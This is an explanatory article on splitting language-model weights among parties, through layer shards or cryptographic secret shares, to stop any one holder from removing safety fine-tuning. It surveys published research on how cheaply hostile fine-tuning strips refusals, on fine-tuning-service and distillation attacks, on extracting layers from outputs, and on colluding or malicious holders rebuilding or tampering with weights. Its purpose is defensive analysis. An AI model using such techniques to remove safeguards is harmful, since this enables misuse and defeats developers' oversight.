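# Splitting model weights across parties to prevent the removal of safety fine-tuning

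## How safety fine-tuning is removed and what splitting is meant to stop

Weight splitting divides an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, among several parties so that none of them holds a usable copy. Researchers have proposed it as a way to control a model jointly, to keep an expensive model from rivals, and to let strangers pool their computers. Anyone who holds all of a language model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. Splitting the weights might also prevent any single party from doing this.

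Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind gave an early statement of the idea in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018). They asked whether two or more parties could train a model together so that every use of it and every round of training required each party's consent. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed model splitting as an open problem, alongside encrypted computation and secure hardware, and noted that there had been little work on it.

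### Weights, layers and the cost of removing safeguards

A language model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. Text enters as a list of numbers. The first layer combines that list with its weights and passes a new list to the second layer, and so on until the last layer predicts the next piece of text. The lists passed between layers are called activations.

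The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set a model's weights in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Each mistake leads to a small correction of the weights, and these corrections produce nearly all of the model's knowledge. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then refines the model with far less computing. In safety fine-tuning, which is part of post-training, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers or with rewards and penalties, so that it refuses harmful requests and follows the developer's rules.

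Safety fine-tuning adjusts the same weights in the same way as any other training, and the developer's changes have no protection against later ones. A person with the full weights can therefore train the model in the opposite direction on private, unmonitored hardware.

Safety fine-tuning is cheap to remove because it is shallow. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote Jain and colleagues' explanation that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. Whoever removes the wrapper doesn't have to teach the model anything difficult, since the knowledge is still there. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that hostile fine-tuning has consistently undone the best current safety tuning within dozens of steps, where each step is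 one update to the model's weights. They write that even an attack of thousands of steps "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars".

That price comes from research on fairly small models, so it can't fairly be compared directly with the hundreds of millions that a leading system costs. A comparison within one project is safer. O'Brien and colleagues pre-trained models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Their longest attacks used 300 million tokens, or about one for every 1,800 in pre-training. The attacked models had been pre-trained on data filtered to make them harder to corrupt, though *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that benefit. Removing ordinary safety tuning takes much less training.

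Removing safety fine-tuning can make a model perform measurably worse, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, and removal gets harder as models grow. But the same article notes a successful removal on Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion weights.

### Copying, changing and misusing a model

Protecting a model can mean stopping a party from copying it, changing it or using it for harm. A defence can do well on one of these and badly on another.

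Copying a model means obtaining a version that runs without anyone else's help. Much of the research on splitting aims to prevent this, often for commercial reasons. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes that volunteers train a model together and share the revenue from it, which wouldn't work if one volunteer could take a copy. The paper also counts it as a failure if an attacker produces different weights that perform as well, for a small fraction of the original training cost. Someone who wants a model without safeguards needs to rebuild even less, because their version doesn't have to reproduce the refusals.

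Changing a model means altering its behavior, for instance by undoing its safety fine-tuning. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) treats this as a separate threat from recovering the original weights, and holds that a good scheme for releasing protected weights should make both recovery and fine-tuning for abuse hard. A full copy of the weights makes changes easy but isn't necessary, since some companies let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points to an attack on OpenAI's fine-tuning service that compromised a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than twenty cents and without access to the weights.

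Models can help with misuse even when their safeguards are intact. In a pilot published by the Combating Terrorism Center in 2026, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. All but two of the models had their safeguards in place, and the testers asked each question once, without tricks or follow-up. About a third of the answers gave real assistance beyond what a web search would have supplied. The two models without safeguards complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests, so removal does matter. But a model with weak refusals will answer harmful questions even if its weights are split. Splitting lets the holders refuse requests, since none of them can run the model alone. However, someone has to review the requests, and some cryptographic designs hide them from the parties who would do so.

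### Shards and shares

A toy model with ten layers and three holders, Ada, Ben and Cleo, is enough to show the two ways of dividing weights.

In the simpler arrangement, each holder gets a shard, a readable piece of the model that usually consists of consecutive layers. Suppose Ada has layers 1 to 3, Ben has 4 to 7 and Cleo has 8 to 10. When a question arrives, Ada runs it through her layers and sends the activations to Ben. He runs his layers and sends the result to Cleo, who produces the answer. During training, the corrections travel from Cleo back to Ada. No holder can run the whole model alone, but Ben can still read his four layers, copy them, study how they respond and retrain them, because the weights are unencrypted. His only obstacle to a complete model is the difficulty of supplying the other six layers. Martic and colleagues call this the problem of model completion, and they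 concede that splitting by layers can never be more secure than that problem is hard.

A share, by contrast, is a piece that looks random, and each of the three holders gets a share of every weight in every layer. Suppose that one weight is 7 and that the arithmetic wraps round at 100, as a clock wraps round at 12. Ada receives 52, Ben 81 and Cleo 74. These add up to 207, which wraps round to 7. If Ada and Ben pool their numbers, they get 33 but learn nothing about the weight, because Cleo's number could be anything from 0 to 99 and so could the weight. With fresh random numbers for every weight, each holder gets a file that covers all ten layers but is useless on its own.

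The holders can still run the model using secure multi-party computation (MPC), a family of methods that let parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs or shares. *SecureRouter* (2026), a system for running language models this way, uses the same additive sharing. The toy example needs all three shares, but other schemes set a lower threshold (the number of shares needed to recover or use the secret), so that losing one holder doesn't destroy the model.

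Unlike a share, a shard gives Ben a head start on rebuilding the model. Running the model on shares is slower, though, because MPC needs far more computation and communication than passing activations from one party to the next.

### The possible adversaries

A user of the finished service sees only the model's answers and holds none of its weights. The user can try to write prompts that get around the model's refusals, or can fine-tune it if the operator sells that option. The user can also try distillation, which means training a second model to imitate the first from its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a state-of-the-art model.

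One holder acting alone starts from a better position than an outsider, because it has a piece of the model and sees whatever passes through it. Martic and colleagues make the deliberately harsh assumption that this party also has all the training data and lacks only the weights that others hold. The holders can have unequal roles. Casper and colleagues discuss deployments in which some layers run on the customer's device and the rest on the developer's server. In *SLIP-SEC* (2025), a trusted party and an untrusted party run a model together. The paper proves that the untrusted party cannot steal the model, provided that it follows the protocol and that the division of the weights meets a formal definition of safety.

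Several holders may also collude by pooling their pieces. With shards, Ada and Ben together have seven of the ten layers. With shares and a threshold of three, they can't recover any of the weights until Cleo joins them, and then the three can recover all of them. It can also be hard to know how many separate parties there are. Long and colleagues worry about an attacker who signs up under many names at once, or who keeps leaving and rejoining as a new participant until they have held every block of layers.

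One threat is an outsider who breaks in and steals the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) observes that many safeguards are in the weights themselves, so whoever steals the file can tamper with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Splitting is most straightforwardly useful against this threat, because the thief must succeed several times. That holds only if the pieces are on separate systems run by separate staff, since three shards in one building, behind one administrator's password, would add very little protection.

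In most arrangements, one developer trains the whole model and then divides it, and the other holders have no simple way to check that the developer kept no copy. Splitting the model after training therefore restrains everyone except the developer. Martic et al. and Long et al. both propose training the model in pieces from the start, so that a complete set of weights never exists in one place. The weights then have to stay divided throughout training and every later use.

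Cryptographers also classify adversaries by whether they follow the protocol. A semi-honest party follows it but tries to learn what it can from what it sees. A malicious party may also depart from it, for example by altering its part of the computation. *SecureRouter* assumes semi-honest parties and calls this the standard model. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), which presents a system for private use of language models in the cloud, explicitly excludes providers that deviate from the protocol at will. Its reasons are that providers have money and reputation at stake, that secure hardware already limits what they can do, and that earlier work made the same assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a cloud company that wants to keep its customers, but much less so for someone who joined the arrangement to remove the safeguards.

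If Ben follows every step of the protocol but records each activation that reaches him and later uses the record to rebuild the missing layers, he counts as semi-honest. If he inserts retrained weights into the running model, he is malicious. A security proof that assumes semi-honest parties may rule out this copying without ruling out the tampering.

### The main positions

Published work supports four positions on whether splitting can keep safeguards in place:

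- Cryptographic sharing gives a real guarantee, because a group of holders below the threshold learns nothing about the weights from its shares, however much computing power it has.
- Dividing the layers is enough when training is very expensive, because a holder would have to repeat much of that training to replace the missing ones; Long and colleagues put the figure for their own design at 60 percent or more of the original training tokens.
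- Hidden pieces can be rebuilt or bypassed, a danger that Casper and colleagues consider real for small hidden portions of a model and poorly understood for large ones.
- Open release is better in spite of the risk, because, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues, restricting the weights leaves models exposed to harmful fine-tuning through hosted services, while open weights let people outside the largest companies study, adapt and run capable models.

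## The cryptographic case: secret sharing and joint computation

Fine-tuning requires a working model, because each correction to the weights depends on the model's current answer. A holder with too few shares to reconstruct the weights can't begin, because a network built from those random numbers produces noise. The holder could train a new model from scratch, but so could anyone else with enough money. The best argument for cryptographic sharing is that a group below the threshold can't remove the safety fine-tuning, since it has no working model to fine-tune.

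The argument requires that each share on its own contain no information about the weights, and that the holders be able to run the model without combining their shares. Cryptographers have known how to guarantee the first condition since at least 1979. The second is also possible but takes far more work.

### Additive sharing

The same weight of 7 can be split between only two holders, using arithmetic that wraps round at 101. If Ada's random share is 45, Ben's is 63, because 45 + 63 = 108, which wraps round to 7.

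As with three holders, neither share alone reveals anything about the weight, no matter how much computing power Ada or Ben has. Martic and colleagues contrast this with encryption, which is secure only as long as a certain mathematical problem stays hard to solve.

Ada and Ben can also calculate with their shares. Suppose the weight has to multiply an input of 5 that both can see. Ada computes 45 × 5 = 225, which wraps round to 23. Ben computes 63 × 5 = 315, which wraps round to 12. Their results add up to 35, the correct product, and they exchanged no messages to get them. They must not combine the results yet, because anyone who knows the input was 5 and the output was 35 can divide to get the weight, 7. In a real network, the intermediate results therefore stay in shares until the last layer.

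Addition is just as easy. If Ada and Ben hold shares of two numbers, each adds their own two shares to get a share of the sum.

Real weights are fractions, and many are negative. Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026) describe the usual conversion to integers in *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*. They multiply each number by 2<sup>16</sup> and round it, so 1.5 becomes 98,304. The arithmetic wraps around at 2<sup>64</sup>, as it already does on ordinary processors, and the upper half of the range represents negative numbers. The conversion loses very little accuracy. Their system's predictions were within 0.02 percent of those of the same model run normally.

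### Shamir's threshold scheme

With additive sharing, the model is lost if Ben loses his file. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) showed how to avoid this. It starts from a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

Shamir's solution uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. To share the weight 7 among Ada, Ben and Cleo so that any two can recover it, a computer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 7 + 3x, whose height at x = 0 is the secret. Ada gets the height at x = 1, which is 10. Ben gets the height at x = 2, which is 13, and Cleo gets the height at x = 3, which is 16.

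The line rises by 3 from Ada's point to Ben's, so they go back one step from 10 and get 7. Ada and Cleo see a rise of 6 over two steps, which is also 3 per step and gives the same secret. Ben and Cleo go back two steps from 13 and also get 7. Ada alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. Exactly one such line exists for every possible weight, and the random slope makes all of them equally likely. In general, the arithmetic has to wrap round at a prime number such as 101 so that division always works, but the numbers in this example are too small to wrap round.

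For a threshold of three, the computer picks a random parabola instead, which takes three points to determine. A threshold of k requires a polynomial of degree k − 1. Each share is no larger than the number being shared.

The holders can also replace all the shares without changing the weight, by drawing a new random line through the same starting height. A thief who copies Ada's share in March and Ben's in June then learns nothing about the weight if the holders replaced their shares in between, because the two copies come from different lines. Old shares remain dangerous if their holders keep them, however, and Shamir notes that a share is gone only when even its holder can no longer access it.

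### Running a transformer on shares

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of computation. The first, which makes up most of the total, multiplies activations by large tables of weights and adds up the results. The second applies functions that are not simple sums and products, such as checking whether a number is negative.

The multiplication above was easy because Ada and Ben could both see the input. Inside the network, they can't see the activations, since those would reveal information about the weights. Suppose the input 5 is secret too, and Ada holds a share of 30 and Ben a share of 76. The full product includes Ada's weight share, 45, times Ben's input share, 76, and neither can compute that without seeing the other's number.

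The standard remedy, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, is to prepare two random numbers and their product in advance and give each party a share of each. Here the random numbers are 6 and 2.

| Secret value | Ada's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|
| Weight: 7 | 45 | 63 |
| Activation: 5 | 30 | 76 |
| First random number: 6 | 50 | 57 |
| Second random number: 2 | 20 | 83 |
| Product of the random numbers: 12 | 90 | 23 |

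Ada and Ben each subtract their share of the first random number from their share of the weight, and their share of the second random number from their share of the activation. They exchange and combine the results, and learn that the differences are 1 and 3. They learn nothing about the weight or the activation, because they don't know the random numbers. They can now write the multiplication as (6 + 1) × (2 + 3), which expands to 12 + 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 + 1 × 3. Both know the 1 and the 3, and they already hold shares of the 12, the 2 and the 6. Ada computes 90 + 1 × 20 + 3 × 50 + 1 × 3 = 263, which wraps round to 61. Ben computes 23 + 1 × 83 + 3 × 57 = 277, which wraps round to 75. Their results add up to 136, which wraps round to 35.

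The parties can use each set of random numbers only once. If they masked two weights with the same number, the differences they announced would reveal how far apart the weights are. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), a system for running language models on two servers, rules out such reuse for this reason.

Someone also has to prepare the random numbers. Pentyala and colleagues give the job to a trusted dealer, who never sees the data but must not collude with either server. If the dealer told Ben that the first random number was 6, Ben could add the public difference of 1 to get the weight. People who split a model because they don't trust one another will have difficulty finding such a dealer. They can prepare the numbers jointly instead, but this takes much more communication or computation.

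Functions that aren't simple sums and products are harder to compute on shares. The simplest is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. It is hard to compute because a single share doesn't reveal whether the secret number is negative. In an example from Pentyala and colleagues, where the arithmetic wraps round at 256, one server has a share of 201. The secret number is 5 if the other server has 60, and −5 if it has 50. The classic method for finding the sign works through the number bit by bit and can take about 64 rounds of messages for a 64-bit number.

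A newer technique called function secret sharing, which hides a function rather than a number, reduces this to three rounds. The dealer picks a random mask, and the servers reveal the masked number (the secret number plus the mask), which looks random. Whether the secret number is negative depends partly on whether the lower bits of the masked number fall below a threshold that only the dealer knows. The dealer has already split this comparison into two keys. Each server applies its key to the masked number without exchanging any messages and gets a share of the yes-or-no answer. Turning that answer into the result of the ReLU then takes two multiplications of the kind described above.

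A key could be a table with one random-looking entry for every possible masked number, but for 63-bit numbers the table would be too large to store. Pentyala and colleagues compress it with AES, a standard cipher, so their keys hide the comparison only from someone who can't break AES. This matters little in practice, because nobody is known to be able to break it. But the claim that even unlimited computing power wouldn't help an attacker holds only for the stored shares, not for every protocol that runs on them.

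Transformers need several functions that are harder than ReLU. The attention step weighs how relevant each word is to the others. It multiplies pairs of secret activations to get scores, then applies softmax to turn the scores into proportions that add up to one. Designers usually split softmax into exponentials and a division, according to *SecDTD* (2026), a system that speeds up private transformers by dropping less important tokens. Layer normalisation, which keeps activations within a steady range, requires dividing by a square root.

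Designers usually replace such functions with approximations made of additions, multiplications and comparisons. For the activation function GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, *EncFormer* (2026) uses an approximation from the earlier system BOLT. It leaves inputs above 2.7 unchanged, sets inputs below −2.7 to zero, and applies a fourth-degree polynomial in between. The servers use secret bits to select the right piece, so neither learns which one applied. Other systems switch to garbled circuits, which are encrypted logic circuits, for the difficult functions and return to shares for the rest, as Jandali, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications*.

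Researchers have shown that this works on real language models. In *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 studies of the security of AI services, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) credit a system called PUMA with the first test on a model of 7 billion weights. Three semi-honest parties ran the model, taking minutes to produce each token. Most of the cryptographic systems in the review had been tested only on models about the size of BERT, a small language model from 2018.

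Much of this research, though, protects the user's data rather than the weights. Pentyala and colleagues treat the weights as public, as do Ma and colleagues unless they state otherwise. Both designs can handle secret weights, but multiplying by them then requires prepared random numbers and messages between the parties, which public weights don't require. In systems with only a customer and a provider, the customer learns nothing about the weights, but the provider still has all of them and can retrain the model. Jointly held weights use the same mathematics, so the principle isn't in doubt. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, which proposed dividing each weight into shares among several shareholders, described this as a possibility that still needed a proof of concept.

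### Reassembling the weights or keeping them apart

Shamir illustrated his scheme with a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a card with a share of the signing key. The signing machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and then destroys the key. The shares protect the key while nobody is using it. During signing, however, the machine contains the whole key, and a tampered machine could keep it.

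If the holders of a language model did the same, they would combine their shares, load the complete weights onto a server and start answering questions. Whoever controlled the server could copy the weights and strip out the safety fine-tuning for tens of dollars, by Casper and colleagues' estimate. Signing a cheque takes a moment, but a model has to stay in memory for as long as it serves customers. A single copy would also defeat the arrangement permanently, since replacing the shares later wouldn't affect the copy. Sharing at rest is useful for backups, for models that nobody is running and against thieves who break into storage, but it doesn't restrain the party that operates the server.

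The alternative is sharing in use, where the holders run the model on their shares and never reassemble the weights. Only sharing in use supports the claim that no group of holders below the threshold can fine-tune the model. Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019) draw this distinction in *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is working towards standards for using cryptographic keys in this way, and its *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography* page explains that the key stays split even during the computation. The project concerns signatures, encryption and similar operations on short keys, which are far smaller than a language model.

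Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers, is another way to keep the weights unreadable. One party holds the encrypted model, and the others hold shares of the decryption key. The first party could run or even train the model alone, but it couldn't read the results without the others' help.

### Why every use needs the holders

When the weights are secret-shared, Ben can't get an answer from the model unless Ada takes part. Every layer involves many multiplications of two secret numbers, and each one needs a message that depends on her share. If she disconnects her server, the computation stops at the next multiplication. An additive scheme requires everyone who holds a share to take part, while a threshold scheme requires at least as many holders as the threshold.

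The same is true of training. The holders run the model on an example, compare the result with the desired answer, and work backwards through the layers to find the correction for each weight. These steps consist of the same multiplications and difficult functions as before. Each holder then subtracts its share of each correction from its share of the weight, without exchanging messages, leaving the holders with shares of an updated model that none of them has seen. Removing the safety fine-tuning would be another training run, so it would need the same cooperation.

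This comes close to the joint consent that Martic and colleagues wanted. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) gives some reasons to want it. Organisations that pool their data, computers or researchers may want to ensure that they all profit from the result. A company might also share control of a model with an outside body to show that it is complying with a rule, since that body would then know how and when the model was used.

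How much the outsider would know depends on the design. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026), the parties start by fixing a public description of the computation, including the sizes of all the tables. With a description like this, Ada could tell a training run from an ordinary question and refuse to join the training run. But if the training examples also arrive in shares, she can't tell whether they teach the model to refuse harmful requests or to comply with them. She would need her own rule, such as refusing all training on data she hasn't inspected. If her server joins every computation automatically, she has in effect consented to all of them in advance.

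Shamir warned that giving every member of a group a veto can paralyse it. A holder who can block the removal of safeguards can also block an urgent repair to them.

### What the guarantee leaves out

MPC hides the parties' inputs except for "what is revealed by the output itself", as Jandali and colleagues put it. A language model's outputs can reveal enough for a user to train an imitation of it. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack that recovered one layer of some OpenAI production models for less than $20, using the probabilities that the service returned with its text. Running those models on shares wouldn't have prevented this, because the attackers needed only the outputs. OpenAI and other providers responded by restricting access to the probabilities, and the holders of a split model would also have to choose what to release.

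The architecture isn't secret either, because the parties need to know the number and size of the layers to run them. This is a small loss. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* points out that the structure of language models is largely standard and often public. Someone who knows the architecture but not the weights still has to pay for the training.

A more serious gap is that a developer who splits a finished model may keep a full copy, and secret sharing can't prevent this. For cryptographic keys, Brandão and colleagues describe a way to avoid the problem, in which the parties generate the key jointly, already in shares, so that it is never in one place. That is practical because a key can be little more than a random number. A language model's weights come out of weeks or months of training, and the holders would have to do all of that training on shares. In 2018, Martic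 and colleagues ruled this out for large networks because of the overhead. Splitting also can't protect a model whose weights are already public.

The guarantee may also fail if a party breaks the rules. Suppose Ben reports 14 in Shamir's scheme when his share is 13. He and Ada then calculate a weight of 6 instead of 7, and she can't tell that it's wrong. A party can also alter its shares while a model is running. According to Xue and colleagues, most systems that use function secret sharing on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, are designed for semi-honest parties and don't check for altered shares. Tampering can damage secrecy as well as accuracy. A small error changes the outcome of a comparison only if the hidden number is close to the cut-off, so a party that introduces the error and sees the result learns something about that number.

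Protocols for malicious parties deal with this by attaching a tag to every shared number. The tag depends on a key that no single party knows, so a party that changes its share can't produce a matching tag except by luck, and the others stop the computation when the check fails. In the design by Xue and colleagues, the chance that a false value gets through is about one in 10<sup>44</sup> over four billion batches of checks, and checking makes the system roughly three times slower. The design also relies on a protected hardware module at each party, which Xue and colleagues describe as relocating trust rather than removing it.

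Even these protocols let a dishonest party halt the computation at any time and choose its own input at the start. If that input is the model's weights, the party could supply a version without safeguards, and every later check would pass. Xue and colleagues note that preventing this requires a separate commitment to a specific model, made in advance, so that the other parties can check the input weights against it.

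## The case for giving each party different layers

Martic and colleagues wanted every party to have the veto that secret sharing provides, but with low enough overhead that people could still train large networks. By the estimates they cited in 2018, homomorphic encryption increased computation more than 1,000-fold. MPC increased it more than 24-fold and required the parties to exchange more than 16 bytes for every multiplication. Martic and colleagues proposed dividing the model into readable shards instead, so that the parties do only the ordinary computation and pass activations to one another. This approach loses the mathematical guarantee, because a party with the resources to replace the layers it lacks no longer needs anyone's consent.

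### Alice and Bob

In the 2018 example, Alice holds the first layer of a model and Bob holds all the others. They train it by repeating five steps:

1. Alice runs a training example through her layer.
2. She sends the resulting activations to Bob.
3. Bob runs them through his layers, compares the model's answer with the correct one, and works backwards to find how each of his weights should change.
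4. He sends Alice the gradients, numbers that show how a change in her layer's output would affect the error.
5. Alice uses the gradients to correct her own weights.

The two parties need only the forward half of this process to answer a question. Either can block any use of the model, or any round of training, by refusing to take part.

Their positions are unequal, though, because Alice holds only one layer and Bob holds all the others. Bob also has the correct answers used in training. For an image classifier, these are labels that Alice never sees. But a language model learns by predicting each next word of a text, so the replies Bob wanted to teach it would also pass through Alice's layer, and she could inspect them before agreeing to the training.

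Alice's veto works only if Bob can't replace her layer, and the difficulty of replacing it depends on how the parties split the model. Martic and colleagues tested removing whole layers. They expected that a model missing a few weights from every layer would be easy to repair, because dropout, a common training technique, randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

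### Model completion and its hardness

Model completion means retraining a model that has lost some of its weights until it performs as well as the original did. Martic and colleagues define its hardness as the cost of this retraining divided by the cost of the original training:

hardness(α) = min E[ C′(α) ÷ C(α) ]

C(α) is the number of steps the original training took to reach performance level α, and C′(α) is the number of retraining steps the incomplete model needs to reach the same level. E is the average over repeated runs, since training involves chance. The "min" means only the fastest retraining method counts. Hardness can't exceed 1, because Bob can always train from scratch.

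The level α is a share of the improvement from an untrained model to the best trained one. If an untrained classifier gets every image wrong and the best trained one gets 25 percent wrong, a classifier at the 80 percent level gets 40 percent wrong. A hardness of 0.5 at this level means that getting back to 40 percent takes half as much training as first reaching it, which is less than half of the full training.

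### Image classifiers and game-playing agents

Martic and colleagues experimented on two image classifiers, AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet50, both trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They also tested three reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error. A3C and Rainbow played Atari games, and IMPALA played 28 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments. In each run, the researchers trained a model, reset one layer or a small block of layers to random values, and trained it again.

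The table gives the least retraining found, as a percentage of the original training needed to reach the same level. The ranges show how the median amount varied with the missing layer.

| Model | Full recovery | 80 percent level | 50 percent level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 39–44 | 8–22 | 6–18 |
| ResNet50 | 34–36 | 1–8 | 2–9 |
| A3C | 11–66 | 5–57 | 6–42 |
| Rainbow, without its stored experience | 70–71 | 59–66 | 49–58 |
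| Rainbow, with its stored experience | 39–52 | 26–35 | 25–34 |
| IMPALA | 39–51 | not reported | 28–62 |

Full recovery took about 40 percent of the original training in many of these settings. Partial recovery took far less training for the image classifiers, but not for Rainbow or IMPALA.

The number of missing weights had little effect on how much training it took to replace them. AlexNet's first layer has about 35,000 weights and its largest has nearly 17 million, yet replacing either took about 40 percent of the original training. In A3C, replacing the first layer, which has less than 1 percent of the weights, took 66 percent of the original training, while replacing another layer with 93 percent of the weights took 33 percent. Giving each party the same number of weights therefore doesn't protect them equally from one another.

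Reinforcement-learning agents were generally harder to complete than image classifiers, although some of A3C's upper layers were exceptions. Bob still has the fixed set of photographs that an image classifier learns from, but an agent learns from its own play. With a layer missing, it plays badly and has to rediscover useful situations before it can learn from them. Rainbow stores its last million moves, and when the researchers let it keep the moves stored before the damage, the training needed for full recovery fell from about 70 percent to between 39 and 52 percent. This counts against splitting, because a holder who takes part in a running service can collect records of what the complete model does.

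The 40 percent figure may partly reflect how the researchers scheduled the training. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction, in a few abrupt cuts, and performance tends to jump after each one. For AlexNet, the first cut came after 60,000 batches of images in the original training and after 30,000 in retraining. Regaining the 90 percent level took exactly half as much training as it had originally, whichever layer was missing. For ResNet50, retraining took just over a third as much for every layer, and the only cut came a third of the way through. With earlier cuts, both figures might have been lower.

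ResNet50 is also more similar to today's language models. Like transformers, it has skip connections, which add each block's output to its input instead of replacing the input. If one block is missing, most of the information still gets through. Martic and colleagues suggested that skip connections spread what a network has learned across its layers, which would explain why it mattered less which layer was missing from ResNet50. But none of the 2018 models was a language model, and their version of AlexNet had only 26 million weights.

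### Hiding a few layers of a language model

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, tested a similar split on five language models with 1.3 billion to 70 billion weights. In their scenario, a company lets a customer run its model on the customer's own computers but hides a few layers in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The customer can read all the other layers and so is in Bob's position.

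To copy the model, the customer collects its answers and trains random replacement layers on them. Huang and colleagues gave this attack 51,000 examples and scored the copies on 16 benchmarks, as a percentage of the original model's score. For Llama2-70B, the largest of the five, the results depended heavily on which layers were hidden:

| Hidden layers | Average | Common sense (PIQA) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Maths problems (GSM8K) |
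|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 77.9 | 99.3 | 96.7 | 79.6 |
| First two layers | 21.9 | 62.6 | 36.8 | about 0 |
| All but the first six | 21.8 | 59.8 | 38.3 | about 0 |
| Everything | 22.8 | 63.0 | 36.5 | about 0 |

Hiding only the last layer, as an earlier system called DarkneTZ did, failed badly. The attacker's copy was nearly as good as the original at common-sense reasoning and exam questions, though it kept only 59 percent of the original's programming score and 40 percent of its score on one test of factual knowledge. Huang and colleagues recommend hiding the first two of the model's 80 layers, a design they call SOLID, which worked about as well as hiding all 80. Two other versions of the attack gave almost the same averages.

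An average of 22 percent means the copy had learned almost nothing. PIQA offers two answers to each question, so random guessing would still earn about 60 percent of a good model's score. The 78 readable layers gave the attacker no measurable benefit.

But the comparison with hiding everything is less impressive than it sounds, because in that case the attacker started with 70 billion random weights and had 51,000 examples, far too few to train a language model. Both attacks failed completely, so the scores don't indicate which would have succeeded first with more data. Martic and colleagues measured how much training was needed to reach a fixed performance, whereas Huang and colleagues measured performance after a fixed amount of training. The hardness of completing Llama2-70B without its first two layers is therefore still unknown. It could be close to 1, or an attack with ten million examples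 instead of 51,000 might show that it is a small fraction of that.

Huang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to hide early layers. They analyse a simplified transformer in which one layer is an imperfect replacement and the others are unchanged. If the replacement comes early enough, the later layers amplify its error until the activations are the same for every word of the input, so the model can no longer tell the words apart. After a late replacement, too few layers remain for this to happen. The proof concerns networks with an unlimited number of layers and doesn't cover an attacker who also retrains the other layers.

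The boundary between early and late layers varied a lot between models. In Llama2-7B, hiding any one layer up to about the fourteenth gave good protection. In Phi-2, a smaller model, only hiding the very first layers gave good protection. SOLID determines how many layers to hide in each model by filling the hidden layers with random weights and measuring how badly the model then predicts text. It hides more layers, starting from the first, until the damage is within 5 percent of the damage from hiding every layer.

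This test is quick because it needs no retraining, but that also means it measures the initial damage and not the difficulty of repair. Greater initial damage doesn't always mean harder repair. In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, Wietrzykowski (2026) added noise to one layer of a small model at a time and then retrained that layer. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, started at 22.6. Noise in the last layer raised it to 1,289, but 200 steps of retraining brought it down to 41.5. Noise in the second layer raised it to only 55, but the same retraining left it at 49. This is weak evidence, since the model had just 135 million weights and the test consisted of ten sentences. It fits SOLID's preference for early layers, but it is also a reason to check that choice by measuring recovery directly.

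SOLID protects the model against copying but does not prevent customers from changing it. It hides only a few layers so that customers can fine-tune the rest, and the customised models scored within 4 percent of fully fine-tuned models.

### Repairing or doing without the missing layers

For reasons unrelated to model theft, engineers have also studied the effects of losing layers. Some want training to survive the loss of a computer, and others remove layers to make a model smaller and faster. Their results suggest that small gaps in the middle of a language model can take little compute to repair.

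Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, divided language models into blocks of consecutive layers and deleted whole blocks at random during training. They filled each gap with a weighted average of the neighbouring blocks and continued training. Their largest model had 1.5 billion weights and six blocks, each with a 16 percent chance of being deleted in any hour. After 30,000 rounds of training, its perplexity was 17.6, compared with 16.1 for a model that lost no blocks. Filling the gaps with random weights, as the attacks on SOLID did, worked much worse.

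The method didn't work for the first and last blocks, which have only one neighbour and serve different functions from the rest. To make those replaceable, Blagoev and colleagues had to change the training beforehand so that neighbouring blocks learned to perform their functions. The method also can't replace two adjacent blocks at once. The model was still being trained, so the repair came partly from training that a thief would have to do separately.

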